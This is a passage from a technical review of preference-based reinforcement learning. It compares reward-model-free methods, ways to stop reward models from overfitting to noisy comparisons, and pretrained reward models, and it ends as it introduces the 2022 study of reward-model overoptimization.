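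Hejna and Sadigh describe their method as equal to or better than the re-tuned feedforward reward on six of the eight datasets, counting scores within about 5% as equal. Their method's average score is higher on only two, the hopper's medium-replay data and the can-moving task with mixed operators.

They also emphasise that Inverse Preference Learning's results varied less between seeds. Its standard deviation, averaged over the eight datasets, was 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the re-tuned feedforward reward and 9.1 for the transformer. They attribute this to having no reward model whose errors can spread to the Q-function. However, the gap between the first two comes entirely from the hopper's medium-replay data, where the standard deviations were 6.7 and 35.0. On the other seven datasets, they averaged 4.5 and 4.4.

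Removing the penalty lowered the average from 79.2 to 38.0. Removing random crops of the segments lowered it to 74.2, and more than half of that loss came from the hopper's medium-expert data. Moderate changes in λ often made little difference, but the researchers set it to 0.5 in locomotion and 4 with the robot arm, while their feedforward reward model used the same settings in both. λ therefore still needs tuning, although tuning one value is less work than making a whole set of choices.

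The method can also be unstable. The implied reward and the policy both change throughout training, and scores often peaked early and then fell. On the hopper's medium-replay data, the policy would have beaten the transformer's 84.5 if training had stopped at the right time, but it ended at 73.6. The designer no longer has to choose a stopping point for the reward model but may need one for the policy, which is harder to judge offline because the policy can't be run to test it.

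### From 500 to 4,000 comparisons

The robot-arm experiments with scripted labels compare the two approaches at four budgets. The table gives the average success rate over five tasks, with five seeds for each.

| Comparisons | Feedforward reward | Inverse Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| 1,000 | 48.1% | 48.9% |
| 2,000 | 46.3% | 55.1% |
| 4,000 | 60.3% | 62.6% |

The two are close except at 2,000 comparisons. Most of that gap comes from the plate-sliding task, where success with the feedforward reward fell from 57% at 1,000 comparisons to 24% at 2,000, then recovered at 4,000. Hejna and Sadigh drew the pairs at random and suggest that some sets of comparisons were easier to learn from than others.

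In these tests, both methods trained their policies only on the compared segments, each 25 steps long, so more comparisons also gave the policies more behaviour to learn from. The number of recorded steps, counting repeats, rose from 25,000 to 200,000. The gains from more comparisons therefore overstate how much the labels alone helped.

For each budget, the researchers also report the highest point on the learning curve, averaged over seeds. A designer who didn't know the true success rate couldn't choose this point.

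### A budget of 14,000 parameters

Hejna and Sadigh also compared the methods when each whole system had about 14,000 parameters. Within that limit, Inverse Preference Learning used networks with two layers of 64 units, while the system with a reward model used two layers of 35. A third system had a reward model and layers of 64 units, for a total of 34,892 parameters. The table shows success averaged over the four budgets from 500 to 4,000 comparisons. It also includes the full-size systems from the main experiments, whose networks have three layers of 256 units.

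| Task | Reward model, 35 units | Reward model, 64 units | Reward model, full size | No reward model, 64 units | No reward model, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 87.4% | 51.8% | 62.1% | 80.4% | 68.5% |
| Opening a drawer | 15.0% | 51.0% | 84.4% | 94.5% | 81.7% |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 39.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 58.5% | 51.9% |
| Sliding a plate | 52.1% | 48.2% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 54.8% |

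At the same parameter budget, Inverse Preference Learning did much better than the method with a reward network at opening the drawer and clearly better at sweeping. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward capacity, because reducing the layers from 64 units to 35 shrinks every network. The reward network falls from about 7,000 parameters to 2,800, as do the policy and each Q-network. The smaller version may fail to open the drawer because the reward model is too small, because the Q-networks can't represent the value of its rewards, or because the policy can't represent the movement.

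The small version of Inverse Preference Learning also uses a different learning algorithm, advantage-weighted actor-critic, which saves parameters by using one Q-network and no value network. The parameter counts of the systems with a reward model are consistent with two Q-networks and a value network, as in implicit Q-learning. The change of algorithm may explain much of the result, since the small version also beat the full-size version on three of the four tasks.

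The button-pressing results are hard to explain by network size. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the poor results with 64 units to overfitting on a simple task. Overfitting should ease with more comparisons, yet the gap was largest at 4,000 comparisons, where success was 99% with 35 units and 43% with 64. The full-size system reached 78% with the same number of comparisons. An experiment to isolate reward capacity would have to vary the reward network while keeping the policy, Q-networks and algorithm fixed.

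### Training only a policy

Contrastive Preference Learning goes further and removes the Q-function too. It assumes that judges go by regret and prefer the segment closer to the best decisions. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, so it measures regret with the sign reversed. If the best policy also gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, the advantage of an action equals α log π(a | s), where π is that policy and α sets the size of the bonus. The total advantage can then take the place of the total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula:

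$$P_\pi(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(A_\pi(\sigma^1)-A_\pi(\sigma^2))}}, \qquad A_\pi(\sigma)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the first segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the second 0.2 and 0.5. With α and γ equal to 1, the products are 0.2 and 0.1, so the predicted probability of preferring the first segment is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. Training raises the probability of the actions in the preferred segment relative to those in the other. The policy has no arbitrary additive constant, as a reward model does, because its probabilities must add up to 1.

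With 10,000 scripted comparisons, Hejna and colleagues' policies outperformed those trained with a reward model and implicit Q-learning in five of six robot-arm tasks. The labels suited their method, though, because the team computed them from regret relative to a fully trained policy.

With only 100 or 500 human comparisons, Hejna and colleagues had to add a network back. They first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, using an architecture from Kim and colleagues, and then used it to label many more pairs. This model doesn't give a reward for each step, but it has to generalise from the same few labels, so it presumably needs tuning for the same reasons as a reward network. The resulting policies averaged 84.8 on the four locomotion datasets, compared with 80.1 for the feedforward reward model and 88.1 for the transformer. The weakest result was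 48.3 on the walker's medium-replay data, where both reward models scored above 70. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels for that dataset came from one person following fixed rules and don't reflect regret.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training language models, is closely related to both methods. Hejna and Sadigh show that one version of Inverse Preference Learning reduces to DPO when each segment is a single step and both segments start from the same state. DPO trains on fixed comparisons, while the usual alternative uses a reward model to score new outputs as the policy changes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several recent studies in which learning from new outputs often worked better.

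### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the contrastive loss to labels from Gemini, a model that processes images and text. With 10,000 comparisons, the policies succeeded 70.0% of the time across four simulated robot-arm tasks. A baseline that trains a reward model on labels from a similar source reached 61.7%. In its original form, the baseline compares single images, while Luu and colleagues showed Gemini three frames from each segment, so better labels may explain part of the gain. With error-free scripted labels, the contrastive method reached 78.3%.

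Their method still needed some tuning. They adjusted the policy's dropout rate to handle wrong labels, and leaving out ties often helped. Labeling 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each, which is about as fast as the contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues worked.

Methods without a reward model can fail badly when the recorded behaviour is poor. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used data from agents that had explored without any task, and 2,000 scripted comparisons. The table shows average returns over four tasks per robot, out of a possible 1,000. LiRE, OPRL and CLARIFY use a reward model, while DPPO, OPPO and the paper's own method, FB-PbRL, do not.

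| Robot | DPPO | OPPO | LiRE | OPRL | CLARIFY | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 313 | 276 | 272 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 247 | 232 | 254 | 249 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 379 | 631 | 603 | 847 |
| Point mass | 16 | 24 | 102 | 337 | 318 | 571 |

DPPO and OPPO hardly ever reached the goal in the point-mass tasks. LiRE also did poorly there, but scored at least four times as high as either of them. OPRL and CLARIFY could choose which pairs to ask about, an advantage unrelated to having a reward model. With human labels, the ranking depended on the task. DPPO scored 76 and LiRE 5 on one dataset of a robot hand twirling a pen, while LiRE succeeded 70% of the time at pressing a button and DPPO 50%.

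FB-PbRL first uses the unlabelled behaviour to learn features of states and actions that predict where different policies will go, which leaves less to learn from the comparisons. A vector, typically of a few hundred numbers, then specifies both the task and the policy for it. If the features stay fixed, the implied reward is linear in them, and finding the vector amounts to logistic regression. The full method also adjusts the features, so it is more flexible than the vector's size suggests. Using 200 comparisons instead of 2,000 lowered its scores on the quadruped by only about 10%.

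Yang and colleagues also tested a version that starts from the same features but fits a Bradley-Terry reward model before fine-tuning. It averaged 537 on the cheetah and 714 on the quadruped, compared with 622 and 847 for the version without a reward model. Since both versions start from the same features, this result is better evidence against a separate reward model than the comparison with DPPO or LiRE. The difference could also come from how the preference comparisons reshape the features during fine-tuning. On the walker tasks, FB-PbRL passed the strongest baseline after about an hour of fine-tuning. That hour doesn't include the time to learn the features, which a designer can reuse for several tasks with the same robot.

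## Stopping a reward model from overfitting the comparisons

There are four common signs that a separate reward network is overfitting. The network is less accurate on held-out comparisons than on its training comparisons, its rewards keep growing, the members of an ensemble disagree, and the policy does well on the learned reward but badly on the true one. Only the last sign requires access to the true reward.

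### Reading the signs

Accuracy on held-out comparisons can stay level while the model gets worse, because accuracy doesn't measure confidence. For example, if a model gets 8 of 10 held-out comparisons right and the total rewards in every pair differ by 1, the average loss is 0.51. If further training makes every difference five times as large, accuracy is still 80%, but the loss rises to 1.01, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing. A designer should therefore track the held-out loss as well. The reward scale also keeps growing when a correct model is trained on error-free labels, so growth alone doesn't prove overfitting.

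Lee and colleagues use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to choose which segments to compare. Disagreement can also be a warning sign of overfitting if it is much higher on the policy's newest behaviour than on the segments already compared. Agreement is less informative, because networks trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same misleading correlation.

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) tracked the learned and true rewards of simulated robots during policy training. In several cases the two rewards moved in opposite directions, even though the policy was penalised for departing from the recorded behaviour. The reward model had trained on a million comparisons, so a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation.

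When there is no true reward to check against, a designer can ask the judge to compare clips from an earlier and a later policy. If the learned reward strongly favours the later policy but the judge usually prefers the earlier one, the model is wrong about the new behaviour. The designer can then add the new labels to the training set.

### A validation set with 100 labels

Holding back 20 of 100 labels removes a fifth of the training data. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, this makes it about 12% larger. The 20 labels also give only a rough measure of the reward model's accuracy.

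Cross-validation uses the labels better. The designer splits them into five groups of 20 and trains five models, testing each on the group it did not train on. This gives 100 test predictions, which lowers the standard error of an 80% accuracy from about 9 percentage points to 4. The final model can then train on all 100 labels. The extra computation is small, since Tu and colleagues trained their reward model in about two minutes.

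An ensemble can also provide validation data. Christiano and colleagues trained each network on a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the comparisons, which served as that network's validation set. With three networks, about 95% of the comparisons appear in at least one training sample and about 75% in at least one validation set.

Both methods give misleading results if the same segments appear in both the training and held-out comparisons, because the training labels can then imply the held-out ones.

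### Stopping early and penalising large values

The simplest remedy is to stop training once the model reaches a fixed accuracy on its training comparisons, as PEBBLE and many later methods do. Tu and colleagues train for up to 100 passes over the data but stop once accuracy exceeds 96.8%. This keeps the rewards from growing further and leaves a few of the hardest comparisons unfitted.

A fixed accuracy threshold doesn't adjust for how reliable the labels are. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the correct reward function has a training accuracy of 90%. A model that gets all the correct labels right reaches 96.8% only by also fitting about two thirds of the wrong ones. A threshold that works for labels from an error-free script may therefore be too high for labels from people. Stopping when the held-out loss starts to rise avoids this problem but needs validation data. Stopping too early also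 makes policies worse, as Hejna and Sadigh found when they varied the number of training steps.

Weight decay adds a penalty, usually proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the loss has a minimum even when the model can fit every label. If a model has one weight w, and w is the predicted difference in total reward for a single comparison, the best w is infinite without a penalty. A penalty of 0.05w² reduces it to about 1.6. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the penalty's strength to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

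A reward penalty acts on the predicted rewards instead of the weights. It made a large difference in Inverse Preference Learning, but it also kept the Q-values from drifting upward, so the result is weak evidence of how much a separate reward network would benefit. There is little evidence that isolates the effect of either penalty on a separate reward network.

### Label smoothing and STAR

Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε and a label of 0 with ε. For a comparison in which the judge preferred segment 1, the loss becomes

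$$L = -(1-\varepsilon)\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - \varepsilon \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)$$

It is smallest when the predicted probability is 1 − ε, or when the total rewards differ by

$$\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.05, the target difference is 2.94, far below the 100 that PEBBLE's bounded rewards allow over 50 steps.

Using the same target reward difference for every pair with a clear winner can distort the reward. If A beats B by 2.94 and B beats C by 2.94, then A beats C by 5.88, twice the target, so the model can't match the target on all three pairs. A larger ε moves the reward estimates further from their true values.

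*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines label smoothing with a change to policy training. It trains a second Q-function that considers only actions in the stored experience, and penalises the policy for departing from the choices this Q-function favours. The ablation tests each part separately. The cheetah score is the total true reward per episode, and the other two scores are success rates.

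| Task | Comparisons | Neither | Smoothing only | Policy penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah | 100 | 491.5 | 579.7 | 609.2 | 713.5 |
| Opening a window | 100 | 10.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 4,000 | 41.6% | 51.4% | 59.7% | 81.2% |

Smoothing helped on all three tasks, with or without the policy penalty, but the policy penalty alone helped more than smoothing alone. Even ε = 0.01 gave a noticeable gain. Tasks with fewer labels tended to do best with a larger ε, which fits the idea that the reward model overfits less when it has more labels.

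Across six online tasks with 100 to 4,000 scripted comparisons, STAR averaged 94% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN and 53% for PEBBLE. On the robot-arm tasks alone, STAR averaged 100%, which is hard to reconcile with the 65% and 81% success rates in the ablation. The figures could both be right if the agent trained on the true reward also fell well short of 100% success, or if the two sets of results come from different points in training.

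The offline gains are smaller than the 29.7% that Bai and colleagues claim. On the human labels from Kim and colleagues, STAR averaged 91.5 in locomotion and 58.7 in AntMaze, about 3% and 5% higher than the 88.7 and 55.9 for Tu and colleagues' method. On the robot-arm tasks, STAR averaged 77.0, below Inverse Preference Learning's 79.3.

### Putting an ensemble on a common scale

Averaging an ensemble's scores works less well if its members use different scales, and training on comparisons does little to prevent this. Suppose three networks score two states. Two of them give the first state 0.1 and the second 0.2, while the third gives them 0.9 and −0.6. The plain averages are 0.37 and −0.07, so the ensemble ranks the first state higher even though two of the three networks rank it lower. Putting each network's scores on a common scale first, such as −1 for the lower state and 1 for the higher,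 gives averages of −0.33 and 0.33, which match the majority's ranking.

Tu and colleagues normalise each reward network's output before averaging, a method they call ensemble normalisation. They introduced it because their networks gave nearly the same reward to many different states, which makes it hard for a policy to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Normalising the average reward enlarged the differences in reward, but also the errors. Normalising before averaging kept the differences while reducing the errors.

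On nine locomotion datasets with 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons each, ensemble normalisation raised the full method's average score from 80.3 to 82.9. Its effect on other algorithms varied widely, raising implicit Q-learning from 73.3 to 74.2 and TD3+BC from 51.9 to 64.1.

Scores on some datasets also fell sharply, which the averages don't show. In a simpler version of Tu and colleagues' method, ensemble normalisation raised the score on the hopper's medium-replay data from 84.5 to 95.6 but lowered it on the walker's from 79.3 to 65.4. Normalising the true rewards made policies much worse on average, so the technique seems to help by compensating for faults in learned rewards.

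### Cropping segments

Randomly cropping the segments helped Hejna and Sadigh's feedforward network. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) had earlier cropped both segments in a pair to the same random length, with a separate starting point for each. The lengths have to match because the model adds up rewards, so a longer segment could get a higher total just by having more steps. The method assumes that a judge would usually give the same answer for slightly shorter or shifted clips.

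Cropping suits a Markovian reward because each step has the same predicted reward in every crop, and only the set of rewards the model adds up changes. Cropping also makes it harder for the model to fit a label using one odd step, since many crops leave that step out.

When a reward depends on earlier steps, cropping a segment changes the rewards of the steps that remain. Suppose an agent fetches a key at step 5 and reaches a door at step 40. A crop that starts at step 11 includes the door but not the key. It still has the label "preferred", so the model learns that reaching the door is good without the key. In a transformer, the crop also changes the position of every remaining step. A designer could avoid both problems by giving the model the full segment but adding up only the rewards inside the crop.

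Park and colleagues also add pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions for unlabelled pairs. They train on a pseudo-label only if its predicted probability is above 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. Adding the two techniques to PEBBLE raised the success rate on one robot-arm task from about 50% to about 100% with a few hundred scripted comparisons.

Pseudo-labels are risky when the reward model is already overconfident. A confidence threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 in total reward, and a model whose rewards have grown too large will pass it even on pairs it gets wrong, then train on those mistakes. Label smoothing with ε = 0.05 conflicts with pseudo-labeling because it trains the model toward a probability of 0.95, which is below the 0.99 threshold.

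This risk might explain why SURF did worse than PEBBLE when Bai and colleagues ran both. SURF averaged 43% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE averaged 53%. Three of the six tasks had only 100 labels, so there was little to correct early mistakes. But Bai and colleagues ran SURF as a baseline for their own method and didn't test cropping without pseudo-labels.

### Why wrong labels are easy to memorise

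Wrong labels have more influence as a model becomes more confident. With the standard loss, the gradient with respect to the predicted difference has a magnitude of 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the label. If a model correctly favours one segment by 3, it assigns that preference a probability of 0.95. A wrong label then produces a gradient of magnitude 0.95, about 20 times the 0.05 from a correct label.

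Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong and the model scores the truly better segment 3 higher in every pair. The 90 correct labels contribute a total gradient of 4.3 towards a larger difference, and the 10 wrong labels contribute 9.5 towards a smaller one. A model that can't treat the wrongly labelled pairs differently will settle at a difference of about 2.2, where the gradients balance. A flexible model can instead fit every label by reversing its predictions for only those 10 pairs, but this also changes the reward for similar states elsewhere.

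Label smoothing does little about this, since the wrong label in the example still produces a gradient of 0.90. Christiano and colleagues' model assumes a 10% chance of a random answer, which reduces the gradient to 0.44, and to almost zero when the predicted difference is 10. This assumption protects against isolated mistakes once the reward model has learned the general pattern, but a mistake that the reward model fits early can persist.

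Another remedy is to drop the comparisons with the highest loss during training, on the assumption that many of them are mislabeled. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, added this to the Preference Transformer as a baseline. They increased the share of dropped comparisons during training, up to a maximum of 30%.

### SARA

Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, replaces the Bradley-Terry model. It puts all preferred segments in one set and all rejected segments in another, without recording which segment beat which. Tied segments go into both sets.

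A first transformer turns each segment into a vector. The method then splits the preferred segments into two random halves, does the same with the rejected segments, and uses a second transformer to turn each half into a single vector. Training makes the vectors of the two preferred halves similar to each other and different from those of the rejected halves. The halves change on every pass through the data, which makes it harder to memorise individual segments.

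After training, one fixed vector, z\*, represents the whole preferred set. The reward at step t is the cosine similarity between z\* and the vector for the behaviour up to that step, so it depends on history and stays between −1 and 1.

A wrong label puts two segments in the wrong sets, but most of the other segments in those sets still have correct labels. The method does discard useful information, though, because a poor segment that beat a worse one goes into the same preferred set as the best behaviour in the data.

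The researchers flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels in six datasets with 100 to 500 human comparisons each. They cite estimates that realistic error rates range from 5% to 38%. The table shows policy scores averaged over the six datasets, with eight seeds for each. DPPO trains without a reward model.

| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | The same, dropping high-loss comparisons | DPPO | SARA |
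|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 70.7 |

SARA leads the Preference Transformer by about one point when fewer than 20% of the labels are flipped, and by more than ten points at 20%. Dropping high-loss comparisons helped the Preference Transformer when 20% or 40% of the labels were flipped but hurt it at 0% and 10%, presumably because this discarded too many correct labels.

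When 10% of the labels were flipped, the Preference Transformer's average performance did not fall, but MRN mostly failed at a button-pressing task. MRN trained online, where a bad reward can do more damage.

SARA did not always score best. On the hopper's medium-expert data with the original labels, it scored 80.5, against 89.6 for the Preference Transformer and 108.1 for DPPO. It also had the lowest score on one kitchen dataset when 40% of the labels were flipped. Rajaram and colleagues report that its overall advantage is statistically significant across 24 combinations of dataset and error rate, but these combinations reuse the same six datasets, so they aren't independent.

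The results don't show that a smaller model resists wrong labels better, because SARA also uses transformers with a width of 256 and the experiment has no feedforward reward model. In another test, the researchers trained SARA's first transformer on individual segments and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to its output. With 10% of labels flipped, the score on the hopper's medium-replay data fell from 83.7 to 65.2, but it hardly changed on the walker's medium-expert data. This test changed both the use of sets and the loss, so it can't show which one makes SARA robust.

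SARA's rewards correlated better with the true reward than the Preference Transformer's at every error rate. But on the walker's medium-expert data with 40% of labels flipped, the Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.14 with the true reward, and the policy trained on them still scored 93.7. As with the trivial rewards that Shin et al. tested, a high policy score on such a dataset is little evidence that the reward model is good.

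Rajaram and colleagues left out AntMaze because DPPO's developers had reported a critical bug in it. Depending on what the bug affects, it could also matter for earlier AntMaze comparisons of transformers and feedforward networks.

### Policy training on a learned reward

Even with plenty of labels, a reward learned from comparisons can be harder to train a policy on than one fitted to the true rewards. Xu and colleagues fitted one reward network to the true reward of each step and another to comparisons of 20-step segments from the same data, then ran the same reinforcement learning algorithm on both. The agent quickly found policies that scored well on the learned reward with the first network, but it often took much longer with the second and sometimes found no good policy after long training.

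Overfitting to too few labels is unlikely to be the cause, because the reward network had about 10,000 parameters (three layers of 64 units) and was trained on a million comparisons. A more likely cause is that a comparison constrains only the difference between two reward totals, while the true reward gives a target for every step. The learned reward may then vary from step to step in ways that make it harder for the agent to learn which actions helped.

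Xu and colleagues scored each policy on the reward it was trained on, so their result is about how hard that reward is to optimise, not how much true reward the policy earned. The result also doesn't always hold, because agents trained by Christiano and colleagues sometimes learned faster from a learned reward than from the true one. Christiano and colleagues kept adding comparisons of the agent's current behaviour during training, which may have made the learned reward a better guide.

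The result suggests that collecting more labels may not be enough to make a method step-efficient. Slow policy training also requires more labels when an online method collects new comparisons at fixed intervals.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the policy to actions close to those in the recorded behaviour. Its average score on nine locomotion datasets was 74.4, compared with 65.3 for implicit Q-learning and 58.9 for penalising departures from that behaviour. All three methods used the same learned reward, so the gains came entirely from policy training. However, the scores are for the best policy found during training, and a designer would need the true reward to identify it.

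## Large reward models built on pretrained representations

In most of the experiments so far, the reward network started from random values and learned all its weights from comparisons. A designer can instead train most of the weights on other data, such as unlabelled behaviour, comparisons from earlier tasks or ordinary text. The model then has much less to learn from comparisons on the new task, so its total number of parameters is a poor guide to how many comparisons it needs.

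Suppose a reward model's last hidden layer has 256 units and the designer freezes everything except the output weights. Training on the comparisons then adjusts only 256 weights, whether the frozen layers have ten thousand parameters or ten billion. The same is true if the frozen layers are random, but pretrained layers make the right weights easier to find. If one unit already responds to forward speed and the judge cares about it, changing that unit's weight fits the labels and gives sensible scores to behaviour that nobody compared. With random units, the same reward requires a particular combination of many weights, which a few hundred labels may not be enough to determine.

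Many designers fine-tune every weight on the comparisons, starting from the pretrained values. The reward class is then as large as for a network trained from scratch, so pretraining doesn't tighten bounds that count parameters. However, a short training run at a low learning rate keeps the weights close to their pretrained values.

### Features from unlabelled behaviour

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* trains the reward network's features on the agent's own experience. The network turns the state and the action into separate vectors and combines them into one. A linear layer is trained to predict the next state's vector from this combined vector. This self-supervised task needs no labels because every recorded step already includes the next state. A second linear layer computes the reward from the combined vector.

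The paper tests two losses for this task. The distillation loss raises the cosine similarity between the predicted vector and the true one. The contrastive loss also requires the prediction to be closer to the true next state than to other states in the batch.

Fifty comparisons of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps. The self-supervised task uses every step the agent has taken, roughly 200,000 by the last round of questions in the walker task. The table gives each policy's true reward as a share of what an agent trained on the true reward earned, averaged over training and ten seeds. A script labeled the comparisons without errors.

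| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | Distillation, 50 labels | Contrastive, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped, walking | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

According to the abstract, the method with 50 labels matches existing methods with 500 on these three tasks. This is roughly right for PEBBLE. The better of the method's two versions beats PEBBLE on the quadruped but falls 8 points short on the walker and 16 on the cheetah. The abstract also gives 83% for the quadruped with 50 labels, but the results table lists 0.83 for a competing method, MRN.

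The same architecture without the self-supervised task did no better than PEBBLE's, so the network's size and form can't explain the gain. With 50 labels on the walker, a different extra task, based on altered copies of the input images, gave a score of 5.6%, against 5.5% for PEBBLE alone, so learning about the dynamics seems to matter more than extra training in general. The features also helped with bad labels. With 500 walker labels, 10% of them wrong, PEBBLE scored 0.61 and the contrastive version 0.81.

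The method helped less on robot-arm tasks. The distillation version collapsed, giving every state nearly the same vector. This makes the next state's vector trivial to predict but useless for learning a reward. States in these tasks are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The contrastive version avoids the collapse because its loss trains the model to distinguish states. It raised the score on a button-pressing task from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 comparisons but made no difference with 10,000.

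### Comparisons from earlier tasks

A robot that has already learned to open drawers and windows has data that bears on doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used such data to choose the reward network's starting weights. Pooling all the old comparisons and fitting one reward would not work well, because opening a window and closing it call for opposite rewards. They used a meta-learning algorithm called MAML, which looks for weights ψ that make the following sum small:

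$$\sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

Here D_i holds the comparisons for old task i, L is the usual preference loss and α is a step size. The expression inside the outer loss is the network after one gradient step on that task's comparisons. The starting weights ψ therefore don't have to suit any task, as long as one step on a task's comparisons makes them suit that task. In the window example, a network with good starting weights would detect how far the window is open but give it a small coefficient in the reward, so that a few labels can push the coefficient up or down.

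Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten robot-arm tasks and tested on six others, giving their method a twentieth of the largest number of comparisons used in the PEBBLE paper. By their count, PEBBLE needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, a twentieth of which is 1,250. On five of the six tasks, their policies performed as well as those trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE learned little from the smaller number of comparisons.

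Each time new labels arrive, the method resets the network to its pretrained weights and refits it to all the labels so far. A version that kept training from its latest weights usually beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method.

The budget excludes the comparisons for the ten old tasks, which a script labelled from known rewards. Excluding them is fair if the old tasks are already solved, but the method saves comparisons only on new tasks that resemble the old ones. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a very different task.

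In tests with human judges, PEBBLE failed completely on a window-closing task, while the pretrained reward worked. People found the pretrained reward's questions easier to answer, probably because the early reward already sent the arm towards the object, so the clips differed visibly. PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door, where slamming the arm into the door is enough. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, which the researchers cite as a case where pretraining constrained the reward too much.

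### Correcting an existing reward

Cao and colleagues keep the earlier knowledge out of the network's weights. Their residual reward model adds a learned correction r′ to a fixed prior reward r⁰:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The comparisons train only the correction, r′. The method assumes, before any labels arrive, that the true reward is normally distributed around the prior, r⁰. The best estimate then minimises the preference loss plus a penalty on the square of r′, which pulls the reward towards the prior instead of towards zero. In practice, Cao and colleagues replaced the penalty with an output layer that keeps r′ between −1 and 1. They tested three priors: a simple distance formula, a reward function written by GPT-5, and a reward learned from 50 demonstrations.

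An experiment on a button-pressing task compared two ways of using the same reward learned from demonstrations. Fine-tuning its weights on comparisons led to a success rate of only 20%, while keeping the reward fixed and learning a correction led to 100%. The researchers attribute the poor result to the abrupt change of loss function when fine-tuning begins. The experiment covers only one task, but it shows that pretrained weights can be a poor starting point even when the reward they encode is useful.

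The comparisons were still necessary, because policies trained on the prior alone never got above 60% success on the two tasks in the ablation. Surprisingly, a prior with its sign reversed also led to 100% success. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the correction, which takes the prior's value as an input and learns to reverse it. This can't be the full explanation, because a correction of at most 1 can reverse the prior only at steps where the prior's normalised value is smaller than 1.

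A good prior also helped when labels were scarce or wrong. With 500 comparisons instead of 5,000, models with the distance formula or GPT-5's reward still succeeded at least 85% of the time. With 10% of the labels wrong, they succeeded 99% and 91% of the time, respectively, compared with 16% for MRN. With 15% wrong, the success rate with either prior fell below 50%.

In the test with human labels, five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the policy did better with the residual model than with PEBBLE. This result is harder to interpret because the interface displayed each segment's total reward above the clip "as a soft reference", which may have made the volunteers' answers closer to scripted labels than human labels usually are.

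The correction network is essentially PEBBLE's usual one, so the gains come from the prior. The prior leaves less for the comparisons to determine and guides exploration from the first step. The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from each effect.

### From a language model to a reward model

The largest reward models score text, and developers use them to train chatbots. The judge sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The reward model starts as a transformer trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The transformer computes a vector for each token, and an output layer turns this vector into probabilities for the next token.

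To make a reward model, the designer replaces the pretrained model's output layer with a scalar head, which is a linear layer with a single output. The head's input is the vector of the last token, the only token whose vector can depend on the whole prompt and answer. If the vectors have 2,560 numbers, the head adds 2,560 weights to several billion pretrained ones. Training usually adjusts all of these weights. The Bradley-Terry formula needs no sum over steps because each answer has one score.

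Unlike a reward model for control, a model that scores whole answers doesn't have to divide credit among steps. That difficulty arises in policy training instead, where a single reward at the end is the only signal of which of several hundred tokens were good.

There is also no separate decision about how much history to give the reward model, since it reads everything written so far. The reward's arbitrary constant does less harm too. It can differ from prompt to prompt, because the judge only compares answers to the same prompt. But a chatbot receives it once per answer, regardless of length, so it can't encourage longer answers the way it can encourage a robot to prolong an episode.

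A disadvantage of large pretrained reward models is their far larger class of possible reward functions. In principle, every answer could have its own unrelated score, so what the model can infer about a new answer depends on the features it learned from text.

### The scaling experiments of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied reward model size while holding the comparisons fixed. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled the comparisons, so its score served as the true, or "gold", reward. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons without label errors, kept 10,000 for testing and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. All the models came from the GPT-3 family.

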